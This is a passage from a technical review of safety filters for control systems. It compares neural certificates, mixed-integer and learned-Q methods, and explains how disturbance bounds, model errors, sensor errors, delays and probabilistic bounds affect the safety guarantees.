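Another approach is to train a neural network V(x) and define the safe set as all states with V(x) ≤ 0. Every state in this set must be within the limits, and a fixed backup policy must lead from it to another state in the set. Training cannot guarantee these two conditions, so a verifier has to prove them.

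Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, use a mixed-integer program for the proof, with 0-1 variables for the ReLU units. The program searches over all states at once for one that violates a condition. Because this takes a lot of computation, they first look for regions that probably contain violations and retrain the network on states from these regions. They run the program only when they find no more violations this way. If the program finds one, training continues.

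The supervisor doesn't need to run a solver during operation. It predicts the next state and evaluates V there. If the value is zero or less, it applies the proposed action. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy's action.

| System | State variables | Share of recoverable states certified | Final verification | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 3 seconds | 2 minutes |
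| Unicycle | 3 | 95% | 52 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Model race car | 4 | 62% | 9 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45% | 5 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Robot arm | 6 | 70% | 70 seconds | 29 minutes |

The values are averages over three training runs. The arm has more state variables than the cart but also a larger certified share, so the number of state variables alone does not explain the coverage. Clement and colleagues attribute the cart's poor result to its nonlinear dynamics. The boundary of its unsafe region is curved, and their search describes such regions with boxes.

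A state is "recoverable" here if the backup policy keeps the system within the limits for 100 steps from that state. A better policy might do this from more states, so the certified share of the largest safe set may be lower than the share in the table, but not higher.

The proof also assumes that neural networks exactly reproduce the limits and the system's behaviour under the backup policy, and that there are no disturbances. To allow for disturbances during operation, the supervisor would have to find the largest value of V over all possible next states, which again requires 0-1 variables. If the disturbance moves the next state by at most d and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, the supervisor can instead use a simpler but stricter test, requiring V ≤ −Ld at the predicted state. The verifier would have to prove the same margin for the backup policy.

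In a more realistic simulation of the race car, with a steering delay and disturbances, the car collided in all five runs without the supervisor and in four of five with the backup policy alone. It didn't collide in any of the five runs with the supervisor, but that result is consistent with a collision rate of up to 45%. The supervisor also braked when the predicted state was outside the certified set, so the proof doesn't cover everything that kept the car safe.

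### Mixed-integer programs solved in advance

For piecewise affine systems, He and colleagues keep a union of polytopes and ellipsoids as the safe set but avoid searching for the nearest safe action. They assume that a known policy provides a safe action for every state in the set. Their filter considers only the actions on the straight line between this safe action and the proposed one, and picks the safe action closest to the proposal. The next state then depends only on the position along this line. A formula gives the positions where the line crosses each polytope face or ellipsoid, so the filter only has to compare these values.

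The drawback is that the nearest safe action may not lie on the line. In the earlier example with the forbidden band, the safe actions at x = 3 range from −1 to −0.6 and from 0.1 to 0.2. If the proposal is 0 and the known safe action is −1, the line search returns −0.6, although 0.1 is much closer. (He and colleagues assume no disturbances, but the same search works here with the tightened limits.)

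He and colleagues solve the mixed-integer programs before operation. For a car model with two state variables and nine regions, they sampled 10,000 states and solved a program for each to check whether the car could reach a small safe set within seven steps. They then fitted a union of simple shapes to the results. In one version, ten ellipsoids classified 96.5% of the test states correctly. Some of the errors may be unsafe states that the fitted set includes, so this figure does not measure coverage. The fitting also does not guarantee that the set is invariant.

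The line search took 0.16 to 0.36 milliseconds, and the mixed-integer filter took 44 to 85 milliseconds. The sampling time was 50 milliseconds, so the mixed-integer filter was too slow on average for the two larger sets. With these sets, both filters kept the car within its limits in every test. With the smallest set, both succeeded in 97.66% of tests when added to an already trained policy, which suggests that the fitted set, rather than the line search, caused the failures.

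In the earlier paper *State-action control barrier functions*, He, Shi and colleagues (2023) learn the result of the check itself. They train a function Q(x, u) such that Q(x, u) ≤ 0 means action u leads from x to a state in the safe set. The worst-case margin J* has this property. They restrict Q to be a convex quadratic function of u, so finding the nearest action with Q ≤ 0 is a small convex program, however complicated the model is. The training data again come from mixed-integer programs solved in advance.

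Suppose the error in a learned Q is never larger than Δ, and every state in the safe set has an action with a true value of at most −λ. The filter then accepts actions whose learned value is at most −λ + Δ. At least one action always passes, because the error raises the learned value of that action by at most Δ. Every accepted action has a true value of at most −λ + 2Δ, so it is safe if Δ ≤ λ/2.

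Like the margin for solver errors, this reserve requires a smaller safe set. Shrinking the set from [−4, 4] to [−3, 3] removes a quarter of it, but the best action at the edge then has J* = −0.2, which allows an error of up to 0.1. The error bound has to hold for all states and actions, including those between the training samples.

He and colleagues tested this on a pendulum between elastic walls, starting from 551 states near the edge of the safe set. With the reserve, the quadratic filter kept the pendulum within its limits from all of them and took about 1 millisecond per step. A conventional predictive controller that solved a mixed-integer program at each step took about 38 milliseconds. Without the reserve, the quadratic filter succeeded from only 47% to 70% of the states, depending on the policy. When an unrestricted neural network replaced the quadratic form and the reserve was kept,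 the filter succeeded from 92% to 97%. It failed from the rest mainly because the solver did not always find the best solution.

### Coverage and cost compared

| Method | Check during operation | Main assumptions | Share of the largest safe set | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit set, Bo and colleagues | worst next state against each face | invariant polytope, correct model and W | nearly all, if the cells are small enough | 0.20 s (2 states) |
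| Predictive filter, Wabersich and Zeilinger | a plan into a small safe set | linear model, valid Ω | grows with the plan, not measured | not measured |
| Simulated backup, Yun and colleagues | safety margins along the simulated path | exact model, no disturbance | 98% of one cross-section (3 states) | 0.34 ms (3 states), 0.62–0.82 ms (10 states) |
| Neural certificate, Clement and colleagues | V at the predicted state | exact model, no disturbance | at most 45–97% (2 to 6 states) | not measured, no solver needed |
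| Line search, He and colleagues, 2024 | crossing points on one line | exact model, no disturbance, invariant set | not measured | 0.16–0.36 ms (2 states) |
| Learned Q, He and colleagues, 2023 | one small convex program | error of Q at most λ/2 | not measured, reduced by the reserve | about 1 ms (2 states) |

The times come from different computers and programs, so only large differences between them are meaningful. All the measured coverage figures and the times in milliseconds come from tests of methods whose basic form assumes no disturbance. Like the nominal check on the reactor, these methods could accept an action that a disturbance makes unsafe. The learned Q is the easiest to extend because a larger reserve λ can also absorb a bounded disturbance, though this shrinks the safe set.

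## Where the guarantee depends on the model

The supervisor checks actions against a model, so even a flawless check can approve an unsafe action if the real system behaves differently. The proof by Bo and colleagues assumes that every disturbance lies in the set W, that the model f is correct and that the supervisor receives the exact state. It also assumes that each action takes effect immediately and that the system starts in the safe set. Any of these assumptions can fail on its own, and some failures are much harder to detect than others.

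### A disturbance beyond the bound

Suppose the supervisor of the one-variable system is designed for |w| ≤ 0.2, but w can reach 0.3. From x = 4, the state can rise to 4.8 − 1 + 0.3 = 4.1 even under the strongest push. If the disturbance stays at 0.3, the state then rises to 4.22 and 4.36 and passes the limit of 5 on the seventh step. The correct safe set is [−3.5, 3.5], because 3.5 is the highest state at which the strongest push can keep the state from rising under a disturbance of 0.3.

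A disturbance outside W does no harm if the state stays in the safe set. For example, from x = 2 with u = 0, a disturbance of 0.3 leads to 2.7, and the induction in the proof continues from there. The risk of leaving the safe set is greatest when the state is near its edge or when large disturbances persist.

The supervisor can detect this failure only after it has measured the next state. It can then calculate w = x⁺ − 1.2x − u, and a value of 0.3 proves that the bound was wrong. This may happen while the state is still far from the edge, but that is not guaranteed.

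To repair the bound, the engineer has to enlarge W in both the check and the computation of the safe set. If the check used 0.3 while the safe set remained [−4, 4], the supervisor would accept some actions at x = 3.7. But the state could then rise above 3.92, where no action passes the check.

### An inaccurate model

If the bound of 0.2 is right but the state grows by 25% per step instead of 20%, the strongest push can hold the state only up to 3.2, so the safe set shrinks to [−3.2, 3.2]. A supervisor with the old model would still accept u = −0.4 at x = 3.5 because it predicts a next state of at most 4, but the real state could reach 4.175.

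An engineer can treat the error as part of the disturbance:

x⁺ = 1.25x + u + w = 1.2x + u + (w + 0.05x)

If the whole term in brackets stays in W, the proof holds unchanged. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) defines the disturbance this way, so that it covers external forces, worn actuators and modelling errors together.

The error 0.05x depends on the state. Suppose the engineer measures it only while the system runs between −1 and 1. The error never exceeds 0.05 there, so the engineer uses a total bound of 0.25 and computes the set [−3.75, 3.75]. But at 3.75 the error is almost 0.19, and the next state can be 3.89, outside the set, even with the strongest push. The bound must hold at every state in the resulting set. If the error also depends on the action, the bound must hold for every available action too.

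A constant bound of 0.4 covers all states up to 4 and gives [−3, 3], which is safe but smaller than necessary. The state-dependent bound 0.2 + 0.05|x| gives exactly [−3.2, 3.2]. The supervisor can easily use such a bound because it has the value of x when it checks an action.

Measurements at a finite number of states bound the error between them only if the engineer also knows how quickly the error can change. The method in *Data driven synthesis of provable invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (2025) therefore needs both sampled transitions and a bound on the system's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the next state per unit change in the current one. In the example, the error changes by 0.05 per unit of x. If the measured states are 1 apart, every state in between is within 0.5 of one of them, so its error is at most 0.025 larger than the error measured there.

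A wrong model is harder to detect than a large disturbance. At x = 3 with w = 0, the supervisor calculates a disturbance of 0.15, which is inside W and so raises no alarm. The engineer can see the error only by plotting many calculated disturbances against the state and finding that they rise with x.

No disturbance bound can cover a limit that the model leaves out. Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, built a supervisor for a robot arm that moves along paths learned from human demonstrations. Their model describes the position and velocity of the arm's end but not the arm's joints. In 300 simulated trials, the arm never hit an obstacle or exceeded its limits on position, velocity or acceleration, but 13 trials failed, mainly because the arm ran out of time or violated a joint limit. Kumar and colleagues plan to include the joints in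 the model.

### An inexact reading

Suppose the sensor shows 3.0 when the true state is 3.1. The supervisor approves u = 0.2, which would be safe at 3.0, but from 3.1 the next state can be 3.72 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 4.12. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig point out in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* that most learning-based methods with safety guarantees assume access to state measurements.

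If readings can be off by 0.1 in either direction, the check at a reading of 3.0 has to cover every state from 2.9 to 3.1. The largest safe action at that reading then falls from 0.2 to 0.08.

The definition of the safe set must also change when readings have errors. The original definition requires a safe action for each state, but the controller now doesn't know the exact state, so one action must work for every state consistent with the reading. For example, the interval [−0.25, 0.25] is a safe set if readings are exact. With errors of up to 0.1, a reading of 0 could come from any state between −0.1 and 0.1. The next state can then fall anywhere in a range 0.64 wide, so no action can guarantee that it stays in the interval, which is 0.5 wide.

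A simple repair is to apply the whole method to the readings. The error in the current reading adds at most 0.12 to the disturbance and the error in the next reading adds at most 0.1, so the total bound is 0.42. The supervisor can then keep the readings in [−2.9, 2.9] and the true state in [−3, 3].

This loses a quarter of the original set, but Rober and colleagues show that the loss is sometimes avoidable. Their filter protects systems in which a neural network estimates the state from camera images that an attacker may have altered slightly. At each step, a verification program computes a range of states certain to contain the true state. The filter accepts the proposed action if it is safe for every state in this range and every disturbance. Otherwise, it applies the action whose worst-case outcome over the range is best.

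That action may also fail the check, but it still keeps the true state in the original set if two conditions hold. Near the edge, changing the action in one direction must improve safety for all the possible states, and the range of possible states must be small enough. The engineer can verify the first condition in advance, but the second needs checking during operation. The one-variable system meets both, because pushing down improves safety for every state near the upper edge. When no action passes, the supervisor can keep the true state in [−4, 4] by applying −1 if the reading is high and +1 if it is low.

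Rober and colleagues simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. Altered images steered it off the runway without the filter, but it stayed on the runway from the same starting point when the filter was used. Each decision took about 0.03 seconds, within the 0.1-second sampling time. Their proof covers only systems with a single control input.

The supervisor can barely detect a constant sensor error. If every reading is 0.1 too low, the calculated disturbances are wrong by only 0.02, because the errors in two successive readings nearly cancel. Regular calibration or a second, independent sensor would reveal the error much more reliably.

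### Between two samples

The check covers the state at the next sampling instant, but a limit may also matter between instants. Suppose a cart is 3.8 metres along a track with a wall at 4 metres. It moves towards the wall at 1 metre per second, and the controller applies a constant acceleration of −2 metres per second squared for one second. Without the wall, the cart would be back at 3.8 metres after one second, so the check passes. But it would be at 4.05 metres after half a second, so it hits the wall.

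A supervisor that reads the state only once per second cannot detect from its measurements that the arm left the certified set and returned between readings. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the arm's path over the whole interval and enlarging it by the disturbance bound. The action passes only if the entire enlarged path lies in the certified set.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) encloses a nonlinear system's path between samples with a polynomial and an error interval. The method starts with a trial interval and puts it, together with the polynomial, through the system's equations. If the resulting error lies within the trial interval, the enclosure is valid. Otherwise, the method enlarges the interval and tries again. The starting state may be uncertain, and a neural network may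 describe the dynamics. If a network is used, the enclosure covers the motion predicted by the network, so the engineer still has to account for the difference between the network and the real system.

### Late actions and faulty actuators

A delay can be more dangerous than a small error in the model. At x = 2, the supervisor accepts u = 1 because the next state is at most 3.6. At 3.6, the next action must be −0.52 or lower. If that action arrives a full interval late, the old action of 1 stays in effect and the state can reach 5.52.

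If the delay is known and constant, the supervisor can compute each action one interval ahead, as it could to make time for retraining. While u = 1 is still acting, the supervisor predicts a next state of 3.4 ± 0.2 and chooses a following action that is safe for this whole range. The highest safe action is again −0.52, but now it is ready on time. The supervisor must also send backup actions one step early.

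The method of Kumar and colleagues has a similar problem when obstacles move. A server then recomputes the certified set while the robot runs, and in their experiment the robot requested an update every 400 milliseconds. The guarantee holds only if the server always returns a usable set and the obstacles do not change faster than the updates arrive. If the server returns nothing, the controller may apply an unchecked action. A backup action verified in advance would be safer, provided it is safe however the obstacles move in the meantime.

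Late computations are easy to detect with a clock. Large enough actuator faults show up in the calculated disturbance. For example, if a valve sticks so that a command of −1 has no effect, the calculated disturbance is about 1, five times the bound. A sensor on the valve would detect the fault sooner and more reliably.

An actuator that delivers only −0.9 when commanded −1 adds 0.1 to the disturbance, so a bound of 0.3 covers this fault. No bound covers an actuator that has stopped working, because without control the one-variable system has no safe set. The system then needs a second actuator or a way to shut down safely.

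### Bounds that contain the data

Most of these repairs need a numerical bound, which engineers usually have to estimate from data. The simplest method computes the residual, which is the difference between each measured next state and the model's prediction for w = 0. If the model adds w to the next state, W must at least contain all the residuals.

*To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) uses residuals to identify W for a simulated system. In one case the disturbance was the ground effect, the change in airflow close to the ground, and W was the interval from −0.0360 to −0.0034. This interval does not contain zero, so the effect always pushes in the same direction. An interval symmetric around zero would have to be more than twice as wide to contain it.

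Including such a bias in the model can enlarge the safe set. If the disturbance in the one-variable system always lies between 0.1 and 0.3, a symmetric bound of 0.3 gives the safe set [−3.5, 3.5]. The correct interval gives [−5, 3.5], because the disturbance helps to keep the state above −5.

Errors can also accumulate over several steps. Conformance testing therefore compares whole runs of the system with the model's reachable sets, which contain every output the model can produce at each step. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls a model reachset-conformant if these sets contain the real system's outputs for all permitted initial states and inputs. A safety proof for the model then also holds for the real system.

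Gruber and Althoff, in *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, identify a linear model that conforms to a finite set of training data and derive a safe backup controller from it. The data show that the model covers the recorded runs, but they cannot establish that it covers the system's behavior for all inputs. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) points to scenario theory, which bounds the probability that new data violate the model.

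For example, if the bound is the largest of 1,000 independent residuals, the next residual has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. The reactor's controller acts 600 times an hour, so this would happen about once every 100 minutes. Most of these residuals would exceed the bound only slightly and occur far from the edge, but the proof no longer covers every step.

In set-membership estimation, the engineer assumes a bound on the disturbance and keeps every model consistent with the data. Suppose the growth factor a in x⁺ = ax + u + w is unknown and |w| ≤ 0.2. If the state moves from 2 to 2.5 with u = 0, then 2a lies between 2.3 and 2.7, so a lies between 1.15 and 1.35. If the state later moves from 4 to 3.8 with u = −1, then a lies between 1.15 and 1.25. For the worst remaining model, a = 1.25, the safe set is [−3.2, 3.2].

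Kiani and Lagoa (2025), in *Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems*, extend this idea to nonlinear systems with several unknown parameters. The parameters that fit the data form a polytope, and Kiani and Lagoa prove that checking its corners is enough to find a set that is invariant for every model in it. The result is certain, not merely probable, but it relies on three conditions:

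- The engineer knows a correct bound on the disturbance.
- The real system is a combination of known functions, and only their coefficients are unknown.
- The data are varied enough to limit every coefficient.

The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. If the assumed bound is too small, the method may exclude the real system without warning. Sometimes the mistake can be detected from the data. In the example, if the state also moved from 1 to 1.5 with u = 0, a would have to be at least 1.3, which contradicts the earlier data. No model would remain, so at least one assumption would have to be wrong.

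### Bounds that hold with a probability

Some disturbances, such as normally distributed noise, have no strict bound. In *Beyond Bounded Noise*, Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026) adapt set-membership estimation to such noise by using a bound on its sample covariance. The resulting set contains the true parameters with high probability, and under suitable conditions it shrinks towards them as data accumulate. But even perfect knowledge of the parameters would not restore the original guarantee, because if the disturbance w can take any value, it can push the state out of any bounded set in a single step.

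Conformal prediction bounds the model's prediction error without assuming a shape for the error distribution. The engineer collects prediction errors, sorts them by size and uses one of the largest as the bound. With 999 errors, the next error is no larger than the 990th smallest with probability at least 99%. This requires exchangeability, meaning that the old and new errors would be equally likely in any order. Errors that drift over time violate this condition.

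*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) describes a safety filter for a robot arm. The filter needs a bound on how quickly the disturbance can change, and the guarantee depends on where that bound comes from. If the bound is known, the arm stays in the safe set with certainty. If the bound is a conformal estimate, the paper claims that the arm stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the chosen error rate, as long as recent errors are exchangeable.

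Such a probability gives a weaker guarantee when it applies to each step than when it applies to a whole run. If a controller acts 600 times an hour and its bound holds with 99% probability at each step, the bound fails about six times an hour. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) therefore calibrates on whole trajectories. It guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the system stays safe throughout a new trajectory, even though the learned backup policy has no guarantee of its own. The new trajectory must come from the same distribution as the calibration data, which requires the same controller. A supervisor that retrains its policy during operation, as Bo and colleagues' does, would need new calibration data after each update.

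The surroundings can also change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the examples of denser traffic and poorer visibility, and notes that engineers then cannot simply reuse the old calibration data. Robust versions of conformal prediction allow for a difference between the distribution of the calibration data and that of the new conditions.

Adaptive versions adjust the bound during operation, raising it after large errors. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use this method to decide when a learned filter should take over from the nominal policy. In their simulations, it led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in situations unlike the training data. They call the result a soft guarantee. The first large error may cause a violation before the bound adapts.

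*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses an adaptive bound Γ on the prediction error to screen each action. In the simplest case, the predicted safety distance must exceed 2Γ, because it depends on two predictions that can each be wrong by Γ. According to the paper, a failure probability of zero would require complete knowledge of the dynamics, which is impossible in many settings.

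A learned model can also estimate its own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) train several neural networks on the same data. Each network predicts the next state and the variance of the noise. Where data are scarce, the networks' predictions tend to differ. The filter divides the noise variance by the total variance, which also includes the variance between the networks' predictions. If the noise variance is 4 and the variance between predictions is 1, the ratio is 0.8. The filter permits only plans for which this ratio stays above a chosen threshold.

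Within this region, Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that their predicted sets contain every possible next state. The proof assumes that the networks do not underestimate the noise there and have negligible bias. It also requires limits on how quickly the dynamics and the noise change. In a simulated test with a pole on a cart, the predicted sets contained all 100,000 trajectories. For the learning experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the filter in ways that they say break the formal guarantees. The simplified filter still led to substantially fewer violations than an earlier neural-network filter.

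In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) instead change the definition of the safe set. From each state in their set, some policy keeps the system in the set for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The confidence level is the probability that the data have produced a valid set. If ε is 0.01 and the set is valid, the system stays inside for ten successive periods of N steps with a probability of at least 90%. The proof uses independent data for each stage of the calculation. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the certificate no longer applies automatically if the same data are also used to search for the set and update it during learning.

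### The price of a larger bound

A larger W covers more disturbances and modelling errors but leaves a smaller safe set and fewer safe actions. In the one-variable system, each additional 0.1 removes 0.5 from both ends of the set:

| Bound on the size of w | Largest safe set | Safe actions at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | [−4, 4] | −1 to 1 |
| 0.3 | [−3.5, 3.5] | −1 to 0.8 |
| 0.4 | [−3, 3] | −1 to 0.2 |
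| 0.5 | [−2.5, 2.5] | −1 to −0.4 |
| 0.6 | [−2, 2] | only −1 |
| 0.8 | [−1, 1] | none |
| above 0.83 | none | none |

No safe set exists once the bound on the disturbance w exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. With a bound of 0.84, the strongest push can hold only states up to 0.8, but the set would have to reach at least 0.84 in each direction to absorb the disturbance. A calculation that let the action respond to w would wrongly put the limit at 1.

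Separate allowances for disturbances, model error, measurement error and actuator faults can therefore add up to use the whole set. An allowance of 0.2 for each gives 0.8 in total. This sum is often too pessimistic because the errors seldom all reach their worst values together, but the worst-case guarantee must cover that case unless the engineer can rule it out.

A more detailed description of the disturbance can recover some of the loss. Wind between buildings, for example, may be strong at one corner and weak a few metres away. *From Space to Time* treats such a disturbance as one that changes over time as a drone moves, so that the drone can use safety functions computed in advance. In simulations and experiments with quadcopters, this was safer than both a naive filter and one that assumed the worst disturbance everywhere. The worst-case filter may have done worse because a very large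 bound leaves such a small safe set that the drone is often outside it, where the guarantee does not apply.

If the disturbance changes slowly, the supervisor can also estimate it from recent measurements. *Disturbance Observers for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses such an estimate to predict how the system will move under its backup controller, and refines it over time. Suppose the disturbance w in the one-variable system was −0.15 at the last step and can change by at most 0.02 per step. The next disturbance is then at most −0.13, so at x = 3 the highest action that keeps the next state within 4 rises from 0.2 to 0.53.

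### Detecting a violated bound

The supervisor can test W at every step by checking whether any w in W explains the measured transition. If none does, at least one assumption is wrong, though the test does not show which. A single large residual may come from a shock. Mostly positive residuals suggest a bias, and residuals that rise with the state suggest a wrong growth factor.

Measurement errors make this test much weaker. If readings can be off by 0.1, the calculated disturbance can be wrong by 0.22. A calculated value then proves a violation only when it exceeds 0.42, so the supervisor may miss a real disturbance of 0.3. A lower threshold would detect more violations but also raise false alarms.

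After an alarm, the supervisor needs a safe set for a larger disturbance bound, which usually takes too long to compute during operation. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) notes that learned safety functions depend on the dynamics and disturbances assumed in advance and are difficult to adapt once in use. One alternative is to train a network that takes the disturbance bound as an input, but this requires more training data and makes the network harder to check.

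For a small system, the engineer can compute several sets in advance. If the supervisor detects a disturbance of 0.28, it can switch from [−4, 4] to [−3.5, 3.5]. The switch works immediately if the state is 2, but a state of 3.8 is outside the new set, so the supervisor first has to bring the state back inside.

### Returning to the safe set

The same problem arises if the system starts outside the safe set. The supervisor can detect this immediately by testing Ax ≤ b, but Bo and colleagues' algorithm does not specify what to do next. At x = 4.2, no action passes the check, and the backup table covers only states in the safe set. The learned controller is unlikely to help, because its offline training did not include returning to the safe set.

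If the set is the largest possible one, no controller can guarantee a return to it. From 4.1, the strongest push leads to a state between 3.72 and 4.12. If the disturbances are uniformly distributed, the state has a 70% chance of returning in the next step. The strongest push is still the best response, and a supervisor should have a rule like this for every state it might encounter.

A return can be guaranteed if the supervisor normally keeps the state in a smaller set and leaves the rest of the original set for recovery. Suppose it uses [−3, 3] instead of [−4, 4]. A single disturbance of 1.1, more than five times the bound, can then take the state to 3.9 at most. If later disturbances respect the bound, the strongest push brings the state back to 3 or below within 13 steps.

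*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* develops this idea for linear systems. The engineer computes a convex safe set for an artificial disturbance and uses a scaled-down copy of it for normal operation. When the state leaves the smaller set, the filter treats this as the kind of disturbance the larger set can withstand, and steers the state back. This makes the certified set smaller and the filter more restrictive. The simpler version is enough if the system never needs to recover from outside the set.

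Predictive filters can recover from a violated limit without an explicit larger set. An ordinary one finds no plan if the current state already violates a limit. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds slack variables, the amounts by which each planned state may exceed its limits. The filter first calculates the slack needed for a plan to exist, then looks for the action closest to the learned controller's proposal within that slack. Suppose the limit in the one-variable system is 3, the state is 3.5 and there are no disturbances. The strongest push leads to 3.2 and then 2.84, so the plan needs a slack of 0.5 for the current state, 0.2 for the next and none after that. The method is designed to bring the system back to the states from which the ordinary filter can find a plan.

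Kumar and colleagues tested recovery on a real robot arm by pushing it while it followed a learned path. In the runs they report, the arm returned to the path and stopped within 10 millimetres of its goal. Their certified set covers a region around the path, so a push that leaves the arm inside it does not invalidate the guarantee. A harder push could move the arm outside the region, where their lookup table contains no certified action.
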